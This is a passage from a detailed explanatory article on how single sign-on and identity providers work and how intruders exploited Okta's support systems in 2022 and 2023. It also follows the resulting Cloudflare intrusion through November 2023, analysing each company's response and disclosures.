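# Identity and single sign-on providers as a route into many organizations

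## How single sign-on works and where its trust can be broken

Single sign-on (SSO) lets a user open many applications with one login. The organization uses an identity provider, a service that checks who each user is and vouches for them to the applications, so the applications don't have to check passwords themselves. Okta and Microsoft Entra ID (Azure Active Directory until 2023) are two of the largest identity providers. A company's email, payroll, source code and customer records may all be behind the same login page.

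Single sign-on eliminates many weak passwords, but it also gives intruders one thing to steal or forge instead of dozens. Since 2022, they have attacked it through Okta's support desk, with a stolen Microsoft signing key, and by phoning employees and guiding them through a fake login. These attacks differ enormously in reach, though news reports often describe them all as hacks of the identity provider. The differences are hard to follow without knowing what happens during a login.

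### One login, step by step

When an employee opens her company's expense application without a current session in her browser, the application has to establish who she is. It looks up which identity provider her company uses and redirects the browser there, rather than asking her for a password itself. The redirect carries a request containing the application's name, the address for the reply, and a random value that ties the reply to this request.

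She types her username and password at the provider's login page. If they match, the provider asks for a second proof, such as a code from her phone, a tap on an approval prompt or a touch on a hardware key. This is multi-factor authentication (MFA). The provider then applies any other rules her company has set. It may check whether the laptop belongs to the company, whether the login is coming from a plausible country and whether her job entitles her to this application.

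If she passes, the provider produces a token, a small block of data that contains her identity, the provider's name, the application's name and an expiry time. The provider signs the token *m* with its private signing key, which it keeps secret, to produce a signature *s* = Sign(private key, *m*). The browser carries *m* and *s* back to the expense application, which runs Verify(public key, *m*, *s*) to check that the token is genuine. The public key doesn't need to be secret because it can check signatures but cannot make them. If even one character of *m* has changed, the check fails.

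Besides verifying the token's signature, the application must confirm that the token comes from the expected provider, is intended for this application, has not expired, and was issued in response to the request it just sent. The application then opens a session and places a session token in the user's browser, usually as a cookie, which the browser sends with every later request. Anyone who has a copy of that session token may be able to impersonate the user.

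An hour later she opens the payroll application, which redirects her browser to the same provider. The browser still has the provider's own session token from that morning, so the provider issues a fresh signed token for payroll without requiring her password or second factor again.

Two standards set the format of the exchange. In SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language), the provider signs an XML document stating who the user is and sends it to the application through the user's browser. OpenID Connect instead uses a more compact signed token, which the application often collects directly from the provider in exchange for a one-time code. OpenID Connect builds on OAuth, a standard for letting a program access a user's data in another service without learning the user's password.

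This design has two weaknesses. First, the expense application checks a signature and never receives the password or hardware key, so anyone with the private key can produce a valid *s* for any *m*, including one that names an employee who has not logged in. Second, the employee proves her identity before the session token is created, so anyone who copies the token afterwards does not need her password or phone. A copy of the expense application's token gives access only to that application, but a copy of the provider's own session token can give access to everything the employee can open. If she is an administrator, it may also let the thief change the login rules.

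Cloud identity providers run single sign-on for many organizations at once. Each organization has a tenant, a separate area of the shared service with its own users and settings. Tenants are easy to create and forget. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft had purged 6.3 million dormant tenants from its Azure cloud as part of a security overhaul it began in late 2023.

### What a person's login does not cover

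Much of the traffic inside a company involves no person. A backup program runs unattended, so no one can approve a login prompt. It instead uses a service account, which is an account for software, often with a long-lived password or token. A script that reads a sales database presents an API token, a string that the application issued once and accepts until it expires or someone cancels it. An OAuth application is a program with its own permission to reach data in a tenant. For example, once an administrator approves a scheduling tool, it can read calendars even if that administrator never logs in again.

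If a company learns that an intruder has an employee's login, an administrator can reset her password and end her sessions with the provider. The intruder can then no longer log in, but sessions already open in applications may continue until each application closes them. For Microsoft's services, this could once take up to an hour. Continuous Access Evaluation, a feature introduced in 2022, cut the delay to minutes or less for applications that support it, according to Virtualization Review's *Resilient Identity Foundation* (2026).

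The same feature lengthened the normal interval between token refreshes from one hour to 24, so that a short outage would not log everyone out. Microsoft also runs a backup login system, which keeps tokens and sessions for up to three days and takes over if the main system fails. While the backup is running, changes to group membership do not take effect, so an administrator trying to remove an intruder from a privileged group would have to wait. Designing logins to survive an outage therefore conflicts somewhat with being able to revoke them immediately.

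None of this affects service accounts, API tokens or OAuth applications. If an intruder has copied an API token, it still works after the company resets the employee's password and closes her sessions. Someone has to know that the token exists and cancel it separately. Rules on a login page also may not cover API access to the same controls. In October 2023, restrictions on the Okta administrator console at the security company BeyondTrust initially stopped an intruder. The intruder then used a stolen session cookie to send administrative commands through Okta's API and created a backdoor account, according to ITPro's *Everything we know so far about Okta’s data breach*.

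Organizations can make accounts used by software harder to abuse. With Microsoft's "managed identities", Entra ID handles a service account's credentials, so developers have no password to store or leak. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft had restricted 4.4 million of these identities so that they can authenticate only from approved network locations. A thief who copied one of their credentials would then also need access to an approved network.

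AI agents are adding to the connections that SSO does not cover. When Microsoft first previewed a product for giving agents their own identities, in May 2025, it found that few organizations knew how many agents they were running. Okta has a similar scheme for connections between applications and for agents that act on applications. Okta (2026) says it aims to pass every such connection through central policy and log every action. If these products work, they will close part of the gap that SSO left open by putting more connections and agents under the identity provider's control.

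### Why organizations centralize login, and on what scale

A company with eighty applications and no SSO has eighty password databases to protect and eighty sets of login settings to maintain, and some of those applications won't offer MFA. With an identity provider, the company sets its MFA policy once for all of them. This matters most for phishing-resistant authentication, meaning a hardware security key or a passkey, which ties its response to the real site's address so that a fake site can't use it. Microsoft said in November 2025 that phishing-resistant MFA prevents 99.6% of identity-based attacks on organizations that implement it. Microsoft sells the product, and the percentage is a poor guide to the remaining risk because the few attacks that get through are likely to come from more determined attackers. Still, the mechanism is sound, and deploying it separately on eighty login pages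 would be impractical.

Departures are the other everyday reason to use SSO. When someone leaves, an administrator disables one account and the person can no longer log in to anything behind it. Without SSO, somebody has to remember every application that person used. Microsoft advertises automation of this work, and of the account changes needed when staff join or change roles. A provider that handles every login can also keep one record of them all, so an investigator who wants to know which applications an account accessed on a given night can start there. Auditors also like having a single record. One customer Okta described in August 2026, an insurance software company, faced a regulatory audit deadline after a merger had left it with fragmented identity tools, and it bought a central system to deal with both.

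Price is a factor, because Microsoft includes a free edition of Entra ID, with SSO, in any commercial subscription to Microsoft 365 or Azure. A business that buys email from Microsoft therefore already has an identity provider, whether or not it chose one.

Microsoft's Entra ID is large by any measure, though the published figures differ. In November 2026, Microsoft's product page listed more than 720,000 organizations using Entra ID, but in April 2024 Microsoft's Shobhit Sahay wrote that over 800,000 relied on "Microsoft Entra". The figures probably differ because Entra is a family of products that includes Entra ID, but Microsoft does not reconcile them. Virtualization Review gives Microsoft's user figures as 610 million monthly active users in 2023 and one billion managed users at the company's Ignite conference in 2025. These measure different things, because a managed user need not be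 active and the billion includes guests invited from other organizations. The conference biography of Joy Chik, who heads Microsoft's identity business, puts the load at more than 100 billion authentications a day, including consumer accounts.

Okta is much smaller and sells mainly to larger buyers. Its filing for the quarter ended July 31, 2026 lists 5,255 customers with contracts worth more than $100,000 a year, up from 4,945 a year earlier. They account for about 85% of the value of its contracts, and 605 of them pay more than $1 million. Okta's key metrics do not include a total number of customers. Okta can count a single business unit of a large company as a customer, so the 5,255 are not all separate companies. Not all of them use Okta for their staff, either. About 59% of contract value comes from workforce login, the subject here, and the other 41% from products that let a bank or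 a shop log in its own customers.

### Three places where trust can fail

**The provider's core** consists of the signing keys and the software that issues and checks tokens. An intruder who obtains a signing key, or finds a flaw that makes applications accept tokens they should reject, can potentially reach every tenant whose applications rely on that key or check. Customers can do little to prevent this. A forged token skips the step where the provider asks for a password and a second factor, so even issuing hardware keys to all staff doesn't protect a company against it. The forgery may also leave no login record, because no login took place, and the victim then has to find the intruder in the application's own logs, if it keeps any.

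SecurityWeek describes how intruders used a stolen Microsoft consumer signing key to forge tokens and break into email accounts. Microsoft has since committed to moving its keys out of software and into hardware security modules, tamper-proof devices that can use a key without letting anyone extract it. This makes keys much harder to steal but doesn't fix faults in the token checks.

Microsoft also divides Entra ID into 117 isolated cells to contain outages, and no cell carries more than 2% of the traffic. A boundary between cells would stop a forged token only if applications on one side rejected signatures from the other, and Microsoft has not published enough about the architecture for outsiders to know whether they would.

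Like any company, an identity provider has laptops, contractors, a help desk and staff with their own accounts. An intruder who breaks into these surrounding systems gets whatever they hold or can do, such as customer files, lists of administrators or perhaps a tool for resetting passwords, but not the power to sign tokens. The breach therefore affects only some customers, and which ones can depend on something as arbitrary as who had a support ticket open that month.

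Support tickets can expose live session tokens. To diagnose a login problem, a support engineer will often ask for a HAR file, a recording of the browser's traffic, which can contain these tokens unless someone removes them first. When intruders entered Okta's support system in 2023, the company stressed that this system was separate from its production login service. That separation was real and did limit the damage in an important way. But customers had uploaded working tokens to the support system, and people who file tickets with an identity provider tend to be administrators.

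**One customer's own accounts.** The provider works as designed but mistakes an intruder for a legitimate user. This can happen when an employee types her password and code into a fake page, a caller persuades the company's help desk to register a new phone, or malware on a laptop copies a session token. The intruder can then reach every application that the account can open through single sign-on. An administrator's account can expose the whole tenant, because an administrator can create users, enrol new second factors and switch off rules that would have hindered the intruder.

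Other organizations' tenants are mostly safe from this. The one exception is guest accounts, which let an employee of one company work inside another company's tenant, commonly using her own company's login. An intruder who takes over that login may be able to enter the other company's tenant as well.

Responsibility divides along roughly the same lines. The customer can reduce the danger to its own accounts by using phishing-resistant MFA and short sessions, and by cleaning a HAR file before uploading it, but it has to rely on the provider to protect the signing keys. Some intrusions fit more than one category. Microsoft has its own tenant in Entra ID, so an intrusion there is an attack on a single customer's accounts, but it can also be an attack on the systems around the core, depending on what the compromised staff accounts can reach. A failure in one place can also do its damage elsewhere.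 In October 2023, attackers used tokens stolen from Okta's support system to get into customers' tenants, while the core login service, according to Okta, was unaffected.

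## The Okta support-system breaches of 2022 and 2023

Intruders have twice targeted Okta's customers through its support desk. In January 2022, an extortion group called Lapsus$ took control of a computer used by a support contractor. In the autumn of 2023, an intruder whom nobody has publicly identified spent nearly three weeks in Okta's support-case system. According to Okta, neither intruder reached the login service itself. The second breach led to break-ins at customers.

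### A contractor's computer, January 2022

Okta got some of its support engineers from outside companies, including Sykes, which the outsourcing company Sitel had bought in 2021. Sitel later traced the intrusion to an old Sykes network, according to The Record's *Sitel blames Okta breach on ‘legacy’ network from acquisition*.

Lapsus$ was a loose group with eight to ten known members, some of them juveniles, based mainly in Britain and Brazil. It tricked employees into handing over access, bought stolen passwords and announced its attacks on a public Telegram channel. These details come from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), written by a US government panel that investigated major intrusions. The panel used the Okta case, without naming the company, as an example of a three-stage attack, in which the intruder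 broke into a contractor to reach its client and wanted the client only for its access to customers.

The intruder was in Sitel's network from January 16. According to the timeline Okta (2022) published in March, the first alert came at 23:18 UTC on January 20, when someone added a new password to a Sitel engineer's Okta account from an unfamiliar location. The engineer did not accept the MFA prompt that followed, so the intruder could not log in. Within seventy minutes of the alert, Okta ended the engineer's sessions and suspended the account.

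However, the intruder also had remote control of the engineer's computer, which was already logged in to Okta. Okta compared this to a stranger sitting down at a laptop left open in a coffee shop. MFA protects only the login step, so it doesn't stop someone from using a session that is already open.

Support engineers did most of their work in an internal tool called SuperUser. It let them trigger a password or MFA reset for a customer's employee, but not create or delete users or download a customer's database. They could not see or choose the new password, so an intruder would also have needed the employee's email account to take advantage of a reset, according to Okta's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the January 2022 Compromise* (2022). This was an obstacle, though perhaps a modest one for a group that bought stolen passwords and hijacked phone numbers.

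### Two months of silence

Okta told its customers nothing until late March. Sitel hired a forensic firm at 12:57 a.m. Eastern time on January 21, according to Sitel Group's *Response Regarding the Lapsus$ Breach*, and Okta sent its own technical evidence later that day. The firm investigated until February 28 and dated its report March 10. Okta received a summary on March 17 and was still deciding what to do with it when Lapsus$ posted screenshots from the engineer's computer at 03:30 UTC on March 22. Okta received the full report nine hours later.

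Most of the delay therefore came from the investigation at Sitel, but Okta was responsible for the last five days. Okta conceded that it should have moved faster once it had the summary, that failing to notify customers in January was a mistake, and that it should have pressed Sitel harder for information.

Part of the security company Mandiant's forensic report soon leaked. Its logs showed Lapsus$ downloading hacking tools straight from the web, as described in ITPro's *Leaked report on Okta breach reveals finer details of LAPSUS$ operation*. The logs also appeared to show that Sitel kept domain passwords in an Excel spreadsheet. Sitel denied this, saying the spreadsheet listed account names from the old Sykes network and contained no passwords.

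Some customers learned of the breach from the screenshots. One showed a box for resetting a password and the email address of an employee at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that used Okta for staff logins. Cloudflare (2022) heard about the breach from an employee who had seen a tweet. Its security team suspended the account in the screenshot, then looked for every employee who had changed a password or second factor since December 1. It found 144 and made them reset their passwords and prove their identity on a video call. The team also compared Okta's logs with the password-reset emails in its own Google records, because it did not know how far to trust a breached company's logs.

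Cloudflare found no sign that the intruder had changed anything. A year and a half later, *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) credited the company's hardware keys with stopping the 2022 attack. The keys would have made a password reset less useful to the intruder, but neither Cloudflare's investigation nor Okta's suggests that the intruder got far enough for the keys to stop the attack.

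### From 366 customers to two

Okta's chief security officer, David Bradbury (2022), issued the company's first statement, *Official Okta Statement on LAPSUS$ Claims*, at 2:15 a.m. Pacific time on March 22, less than six hours after the screenshots appeared. It described an attempt to compromise a contractor's account, which the contractor had investigated and contained, but gave no number of affected customers. Later that morning, Okta said that its service "has not been breached" and that customers had nothing to correct. The same post disclosed that an attacker had had access to a support engineer's laptop over five days. By the evening, Okta (2022) was reporting that the incident had potentially affected about 2.5% of its customers.

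The next morning Okta put the number of potentially affected customers at 366. Its staff had gone through more than 125,000 log entries and counted every customer whose tenant any Sitel engineer had opened in SuperUser during the five days. This was a deliberate worst case, since it included all the customers whose tenants Sitel had opened for legitimate support work.

In April, Okta (2022) reduced the count to two. A forensic firm that Okta hired but did not name found that the intruder had controlled a single workstation for 25 consecutive minutes on January 21. In that time, the intruder opened two customers' tenants in SuperUser and looked at some material in Slack and Jira, which Okta used for internal messages and tracking work. The intruder did not manage to change any settings, reset a password or second factor, or impersonate a customer's user.

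The first number was the most customers the intruder could have reached through Sitel, and the second was how many the intruder did reach. The second has better evidence behind it, although Okta commissioned the work and stood to benefit from a small number. Okta gave the full report to the customers on its original list, who could compare it with their own logs.

Okta's claim that its service had not been breached was also accurate, if "service" meant the core that signs and checks tokens, but it did not tell customers whether an outsider had accessed their tenant. Shareholders sued in May 2022, alleging that Okta had inadequate security controls and had first failed to disclose the breach and then played it down. According to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, a judge dismissed part of the case, and the parties agreed in May 2024 to settle the rest without a trial.

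Okta dropped Sitel, took over management of every outside device that could reach its support tools, and restricted what engineers could see in SuperUser. These were sensible responses to the method Lapsus$ had used, but the next intruder, in September 2023, got in with a password that an Okta employee had saved in a personal Google account.

### A saved password, September 2023

Customers use Okta's support system to report problems and upload files that might help solve them. In 2023 the system also had a service account that could view and update support cases. In *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, Bradbury (2023) traced the 2023 breach to that account's password.

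An Okta employee had signed in to Chrome on a work laptop with a personal Google profile, and the service account's username and password were then saved to that profile. Chrome can copy saved passwords to any other device that uses the same profile, so an intruder who compromised the employee's personal account or a home device could have obtained the credentials. Bradbury thought this was the most likely explanation, but he did not claim that Okta had observed the theft.

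The service account existed in the support system itself, which suggests that its logins did not pass through Okta's own single sign-on, where the company could have applied its usual rules. The intruder needed only the stolen login to enter on September 28, and downloaded a report that afternoon. Okta misjudged what the report contained for two months.

The intruder also looked through the files that customers had attached to their cases. The useful ones were HAR files that still contained an administrator's session token, which the intruder could load into another browser to continue the administrator's session.

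Between September 28 and October 17, the intruder accessed files belonging to 134 customers, about 0.7% of the 18,400 that Okta had at the time, according to The Hacker News (2023). The intruder then hijacked the sessions of five of them. Most of the drop from 134 to five was probably because only some of the files were HAR files, and because the intruder had to use each token before its session ended.

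### What the customers saw

On September 29, an IT employee at 1Password, a password manager company, received an email implying that they had requested a report listing the company's Okta administrators. They had not, and they alerted the security team.

A 1Password employee had recently made a HAR file, a recording of browser traffic, for Okta support and uploaded it from a hotel at the end of a company event. 1Password's *Security Incident report* (2023) concluded that someone had used the session in that file to enter the company's Okta tenant with administrator rights. Okta blocked the intruder from opening the employee's dashboard. The intruder then changed and activated a link between the tenant and 1Password's Google environment, and requested a list of administrators, which triggered an email to the employee.

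The link was the more dangerous of these actions. Okta lets a tenant accept logins from a second identity provider, which is useful when two companies merge, for example. An attacker who controls the second provider can log in as other employees without the stolen session. 1Password learned from Okta support that attackers had done this in an earlier campaign. On October 2 the intruder returned and tried to log in through the Google link, but 1Password had already removed it.

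1Password found no evidence that the intruder had entered any system besides Okta. It shortened administrators' sessions, reduced the number of administrators with full powers and blocked logins through other identity providers. In *Okta Support System incident and 1Password*, Canahuati (2023) reported that no user data had been accessed, and the company later updated its report to confirm that its Google environment was unaffected.

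The attack on BeyondTrust, whose products control privileged accounts, came much sooner after the upload. One of its administrators sent Okta a HAR file on October 2, at a support agent's request. Within 30 minutes, someone using an IP address in Malaysia was acting as that administrator, according to BeyondTrust (2023). The administrator's phishing-resistant login did not prevent this because the stolen cookie came from a session that was already logged in.

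BeyondTrust's settings were stricter than Okta's defaults. Administrators could open the console only from a company-managed device, and the main dashboard required a new MFA check. These rules kept the intruder out of both. Okta's API had looser rules, and the intruder used it to create the backdoor account, named "svc_network_backup" to resemble BeyondTrust's real service accounts. BeyondTrust's monitoring tools flagged the activity, and its staff disabled the account before the intruder could use it.

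Cloudflare was the last of the five. On October 18, the intruder used a token from a Cloudflare support ticket to enter the company's Okta tenant with administrative privileges, and compromised two employee accounts there. Zaman and colleagues wrote that Cloudflare's security team detected the intrusion more than 24 hours before hearing from Okta, and contained it before the intruder could reach customer data or the production network. TechTarget later reported that Cloudflare at first believed it had prevented the attack, but the same theft led to another intrusion in November.

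The attack on Cloudflare came a day after Okta shut off the service account, and Okta had already revoked the tokens in every HAR file that it knew the intruder had taken. Bradbury's timeline suggests that Okta didn't yet know about all the stolen files. On October 18, Okta realized that its copy of the support system's logs was missing the intruder's final hours. When the missing logs arrived, Okta found more downloaded files, and on October 19 it revoked the tokens in those as well and identified Cloudflare as a target.

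Cloudflare's token was probably in one of the files discovered late, and so remained valid for a day or more after the intruder lost access to the support system. This would also explain why the two companies gave different dates for the end of that access. Cloudflare wrote that it lasted until at least October 18, while Okta concluded from its investigation that it ended on October 17. Cloudflare saw the token in use on the 18th, but the intruder could have downloaded it earlier.

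Four of the five customers noticed something wrong before Okta told them of the breach: 1Password, BeyondTrust, Cloudflare and a customer that reported suspicious activity on October 12. The fifth, which Okta notified on October 18, appears to have learned of the attack from Okta. SC Media noted that the last two customers had not been publicly named.

The three public accounts are detailed and agree well with Okta's, but all come from companies that sell security products, and BeyondTrust and Cloudflare used theirs to recommend their own tools. The companies' experience may also be unrepresentative. A company without a security team on call might have ignored an unexpected email about an administrator report and missed one more service account in a long list.

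### Fourteen days of looking at the wrong events

1Password reported its break-in on September 29. Okta disabled the service account 18 days later, on October 17. For the first 14 of those days, Okta's investigators searched the support system's logs but did not see the downloads.

Okta's support system logged file access differently depending on how a user opened the file. If a user opened a support case and then viewed an attached file, the system recorded one type of event, with an identifier tied to the file. Opening the same file directly from the Files tab produced a different type of event with a different identifier. Okta's investigators began by checking who had accessed the relevant cases and then examined the events linked to those cases, so they at first missed the files the intruder had opened through the Files tab.

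The same quirk misled 1Password. Okta's activity logs appeared to show that nobody had opened the HAR file until a support engineer did so after the attack. To check whether the logs were reliable, 1Password's investigators downloaded a file from a support case and confirmed that the system recorded the download. However, the intruder had avoided going through the case, so the test did not cover the route the intruder used.

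With Okta's support staff apparently ruled out, 1Password considered the hotel's Wi-Fi and the employee's laptop. The Wi-Fi seemed an unlikely cause because the upload was encrypted. A malware scan of the laptop found nothing, but malware or some other compromise of the laptop was still the leading theory in the company's report of October 19. Two days later, 1Password added a note attributing the incident to the breach at Okta.

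BeyondTrust had better clues, because the attack came half an hour after the upload, which was unlikely to be a coincidence. The administrator's login method also ruled out theft of the session token through a fake login page, and investigators found no sign of a compromise on the administrator's systems. On October 3, BeyondTrust told Okta support that the breach was probably at Okta and asked it to involve the security team.

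Okta took more than two weeks to agree that it was the source of the breach. BeyondTrust's chief technology officer, Marc Maiffret, stressed the delay, TechTarget reported. BeyondTrust presented its evidence in video calls on October 11 and 13 and requested more detailed logs after finding discrepancies in those Okta had supplied.

On October 13, BeyondTrust also gave Okta an IP address that the intruder had used. Okta could then search the support system's logs by IP address, across all event types. On October 16, the search turned up the service account and file downloads that nobody had examined. The next day, Okta disabled the account and ended its sessions.

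Zaman and colleagues at Cloudflare bluntly criticized Okta's delay, noting that the intruder had stayed in the support system for more than two weeks after BeyondTrust's warning. They urged Okta to take every report of a compromise seriously, act on it immediately, tell affected customers promptly, and require hardware keys on all systems, including those of outside support providers. Requiring hardware keys was sound advice after 2022, but it could not have been applied directly to a service account, because it has no individual user to touch a key.

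Okta defended its response by saying that it had started to investigate at once and had a reasonable theory. In The Record's *Okta defends 2-week gap in response to identity token theft*, Bradbury said the company had suspected malware or phishing at 1Password because attackers usually steal session tokens in these ways. He said Okta had met 1Password and BeyondTrust repeatedly, but the customers' initial findings had helped the investigation only to a limited extent. Charlotte Wylie, Okta's deputy chief information security officer, told KrebsOnSecurity (2023) that the company had initially not believed that BeyondTrust's alert came from a breach of Okta's own systems.

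Over the first weekend, it was reasonable to think the problem was more likely at the customer's end than at Okta. Only one customer had reported a stolen session, and attackers had recently tricked staff at the casino companies Caesars and MGM into resetting the login protections on Okta administrator accounts.

That defence is much weaker for what happened after October 3. By then, two security companies had reported hijacked administrator sessions within days of each other. Both had uploaded a HAR file to the same support portal, and one had ruled out the most common kind of phishing. Even without accepting BeyondTrust's conclusion, Okta could have revoked the tokens in recently uploaded HAR files as a precaution, though some administrators would have had to log in again.

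Okta may also have had the decisive clue earlier than its timeline implies. The Malaysian address was in the Okta logs for BeyondTrust's tenant from October 2. If this was the address BeyondTrust supplied on October 13, as it probably was, either company could have suggested searching for it 11 days sooner. If Cloudflare's token was in a file from the intruder's final hours, a faster search would have prevented the attack on Cloudflare.

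### The list of support users

Okta announced the breach on October 20. In the first advisory, *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System*, Bradbury told customers that Okta had already notified everyone affected, and that anyone who had not heard from the company could assume their Okta environment and support tickets were unaffected. Okta gave the figure of 134 customers on November 3.

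On November 29, Bradbury (2023) disclosed in *October Customer Support Security Incident* that the intruder had also downloaded the names and email addresses of all users of the support system. The data came from a report that the intruder ran at 15:06 UTC on September 28, the first day of the intrusion. The report covered every customer of Okta's two main product lines except those in certain US government environments that had a separate support system. Auth0, a login service for developers owned by Okta, also used a separate support system.

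Okta had known since its original investigation that the intruder had run a report, but had misjudged what was in it. Its investigators had run the same report with the standard template's filters and got a fairly short list. After publishing the November 3 findings, they rechecked their work and noticed that the intruder's file was larger than theirs. When they ran the report again without the filters, the file size came much closer to the size in the logs, because the intruder had downloaded the entire list.

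The report had columns for phone numbers, job roles, last logins and password changes, but most were blank. It contained no passwords, and for 99.6% of the people listed, the only contact details were a name and an email address. Okta also found that the intruder had accessed other reports and support cases, which contained contact details for people with Okta certifications, some customers of its Auth0 business and some of its own employees.

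KrebsOnSecurity (2023) described the announcement as a revision of Okta's earlier statement that the breach affected fewer than 1% of customers, but the two findings concern different harms. The intruder accessed the support files of 134 customers, which could contain working session tokens. For nearly everyone else, the intruder obtained contact details, which do not give access to accounts by themselves. BeyondTrust (2023) wrote in a follow-up that the list contained all 18,400 support users, but 18,400 was Okta's number of customer organizations, and one organization can have several support users.

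The contact details were still useful to an attacker. Many users of the support system are Okta administrators, so the list identified people to phish or to impersonate in a call to their company's help desk. Okta had no evidence that anyone was using the list this way, but recommended that customers check how their help desks verify callers, for instance by video. It also reported that 94% of its customers already required MFA for administrators. If that percentage applies to all 18,400 customers, about 1,100 did not require it, and an administrator's phished password might have been enough to take over the tenant.

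Okta alerted investors in a regulatory filing on the morning of the announcement, according to Board Cybersecurity's *2023-11-29 Okta, Inc. Cybersecurity Incident* (2023). Its October reassurance may still have been literally true for most customers, since a list of contacts is neither an Okta environment nor a support ticket, but most readers would have taken it to mean that the intruder had none of their data.

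In 2022, Okta first reported the largest number of customers the intruder could have reached, then narrowed it down. This alarmed hundreds of customers who turned out to be safe. In 2023, it reported what it had found in the logs so far and expanded its account of the theft as it found more. As a result, thousands of customers were unaware for two months that an intruder had their administrators' names.

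### The final review

Okta hired the forensics firm Stroz Friedberg for a second opinion, which was worth having because Okta had already had to correct its own analysis. The firm found no evidence of malicious activity beyond what Okta had reported. Okta then closed its investigation and made the firm's report available to customers and partners. It had also notified regulators and worked with law enforcement.

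Okta blocked personal Google profiles in Chrome on its work laptops, closing the route by which the password had probably leaked. It added monitoring to the support system and began to change how long the system keeps data, since deleting HAR files sooner leaves fewer for an intruder to steal. For customers, it introduced shorter default sessions for administrators, an optional extra MFA check before high-impact changes, and a way to tie a session to the network where it began. According to BeyondTrust, Okta also delayed most product launches by 90 days to concentrate on security.

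None of this revealed who was responsible. Wylie told KrebsOnSecurity in October 2023 that Okta was dealing with a "known threat actor" that it believed had targeted the company and its customers before, but declined to name it. Most of the IP addresses that Okta published belonged to commercial VPN services, which hide where a user is connecting from. The Hacker News still described the intruder's identity as unknown at the end of November, and Okta named no suspect when it closed the case.

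## The intrusion into Cloudflare in November 2023

On November 14, 2023, four weeks after Okta shut the intruder out of its support system, someone began trying credentials leaked from Cloudflare during the October breach. By then Cloudflare had removed the October intruder from its Okta tenant and replaced thousands of passwords and tokens, but it had missed four. With those four, the intruder had access to the company's internal documents for eight days, and towards the end to its source code, before an alert on Thanksgiving Day, November 23.

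Cloudflare's servers sit between websites and their visitors, blocking attacks and speeding up delivery, so anyone who controlled them could interfere with a large part of the web. Most of the public detail about the intrusion comes from *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, the company's chief executive, technology chief and security chief. They published it on February 1, 2024, the day after the security company CrowdStrike finished a separate investigation for Cloudflare.

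### Four credentials out of thousands

In October, the intruder had used an administrator's stolen session to enter Cloudflare's Okta tenant and take over two employees' accounts. Ending that session did not invalidate any other credentials the intruder had copied. Cloudflare therefore set out to replace the thousands of credentials that had leaked, but staff left one service token and three service accounts unchanged because they mistakenly believed that nothing used them.

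Three of the four credentials gave access to Atlassian software that Cloudflare ran on its own server. Cloudflare used Jira to track bugs and other tasks, Confluence as an internal wiki, and Bitbucket to store source code. The service token belonged to a connection with Moveworks, an AI start-up, and gave remote access to the Atlassian system. A service account for Smartsheet, an online collaboration tool, had administrator rights in Jira, and a second service account gave access to Bitbucket. The fourth credential, also a service account, gave access to an environment in Amazon's cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS), that supported Cloudflare's app marketplace. According to Cloudflare, this environment held no customer or sensitive data and had no access to the company's global network.

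Cloudflare replaced at least 99.8% of the leaked credentials, assuming "thousands" meant 2,000 or more. But the Smartsheet account, whose credentials it did not replace, was enough on its own to make its holder an administrator of Jira.

Cloudflare's reason for missing the four credentials, that staff thought they were unused, is odd. Unused credentials are the safest kind to cancel, since nothing stops working, so staff could have deleted all four immediately. Perhaps they took "unused" to mean that the credentials no longer gave access to anything. TechTarget's *Cloudflare discloses breach related to stolen Okta data* noted that it was unclear why anyone had thought the credentials were unused, and Cloudflare did not answer the publication's questions in time for the article.

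Credentials in daily use are harder to replace. Sourov Zaman, who managed Cloudflare's incident response, said that changing a service credential can take down the service that depends on it, so people double-check first. He was speaking in a company broadcast recorded on October 31, *Okta compromise (and HAR sanitizer for all) special edition* (Tomé and Zaman, 2023). Cloudflare had the information about which applications used which credential, but staff had to piece it together by hand, and Zaman wanted to automate this.

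Cloudflare has not publicly explained how so many credentials leaked. A stolen Okta session lets an intruder act as an administrator, but it does not automatically reveal the passwords of service accounts in other companies' products. Zaman and colleagues mentioned no leaked service credentials when they described the October attack two days after it happened.

The broadcast contains the best public clue to why the number was so large. On October 18, the security team received an alert that one IT administrator had switched off MFA for another, then, within minutes, alerts about the company's password-management system. Zaman said the affected employees' "password manager might have been touched", and that Cloudflare replaced the credentials as a precaution. If those employees opened their password manager through Okta, the intruder may have been able to copy whatever they kept in it, including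 credentials for service accounts. This would explain the number, but Cloudflare has not confirmed it.

In the same broadcast, Zaman said that after containing the October attack, the team was "pretty certain" the intruder was out and would not come back. The probing began two weeks later. In a quarterly report to investors, Cloudflare (2024) acknowledged that the October attack, which it had believed was fully contained, had contributed to the November intrusion.

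An Okta spokesperson said in Dark Reading's *Cloudflare Falls Victim to Okta Breach, Atlassian Systems Cracked* that nothing new had happened on Okta's side and that the company had told customers on October 19 to replace their credentials. That defense is partly fair, since only Cloudflare could replace its own service account credentials. But Cloudflare had to replace them because of a file stolen from Okta, and The Record's *Nation-state actor used stolen Okta credentials in Thanksgiving attack, Cloudflare says* also described Cloudflare's earlier complaints about Okta's slow response. Prince and colleagues accepted the blame for not replacing the four credentials. They explicitly said that Atlassian, AWS, Moveworks and Smartsheet had made no error, but did not say the same about Okta.

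### From the first attempt to the last

The intruder first tried to log in to Cloudflare's Okta tenant and to the Cloudflare Dashboard, the control panel for its services, at 09:22 UTC on November 14, but both attempts failed. The AWS credential worked, but the intruder could not reach Cloudflare's other systems from the environment it opened.

On the afternoon of November 15, the intruder used the Moveworks token to pass the gateway in front of Cloudflare's internal applications, then used the Smartsheet account to get into Atlassian's Jira and Confluence. Neither step required an employee's password or hardware key, because both credentials belonged to software.

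A day later, the intruder used the Smartsheet account to create a new Atlassian user that looked like an ordinary employee, and added it to several groups. The new account would still work if Cloudflare cancelled the Smartsheet account. The intruder who entered BeyondTrust's Okta tenant in October had tried something similar with a fake service account.

The intruder then paused from November 17 to November 20, apart from what looked like a brief test that the access still worked. Cloudflare saw possible further tests on November 20 and 21.

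On November 22, the day before Thanksgiving, the intruder used the Smartsheet account's administrator rights to install remote-control software on the Atlassian server. The software would keep working even if Cloudflare cancelled every account the intruder had stolen or created, which made the intrusion much harder to end. From the server, the intruder tried and failed to reach a console server in São Paulo, Brazil, that had access to a data centre Cloudflare had not yet put into service.

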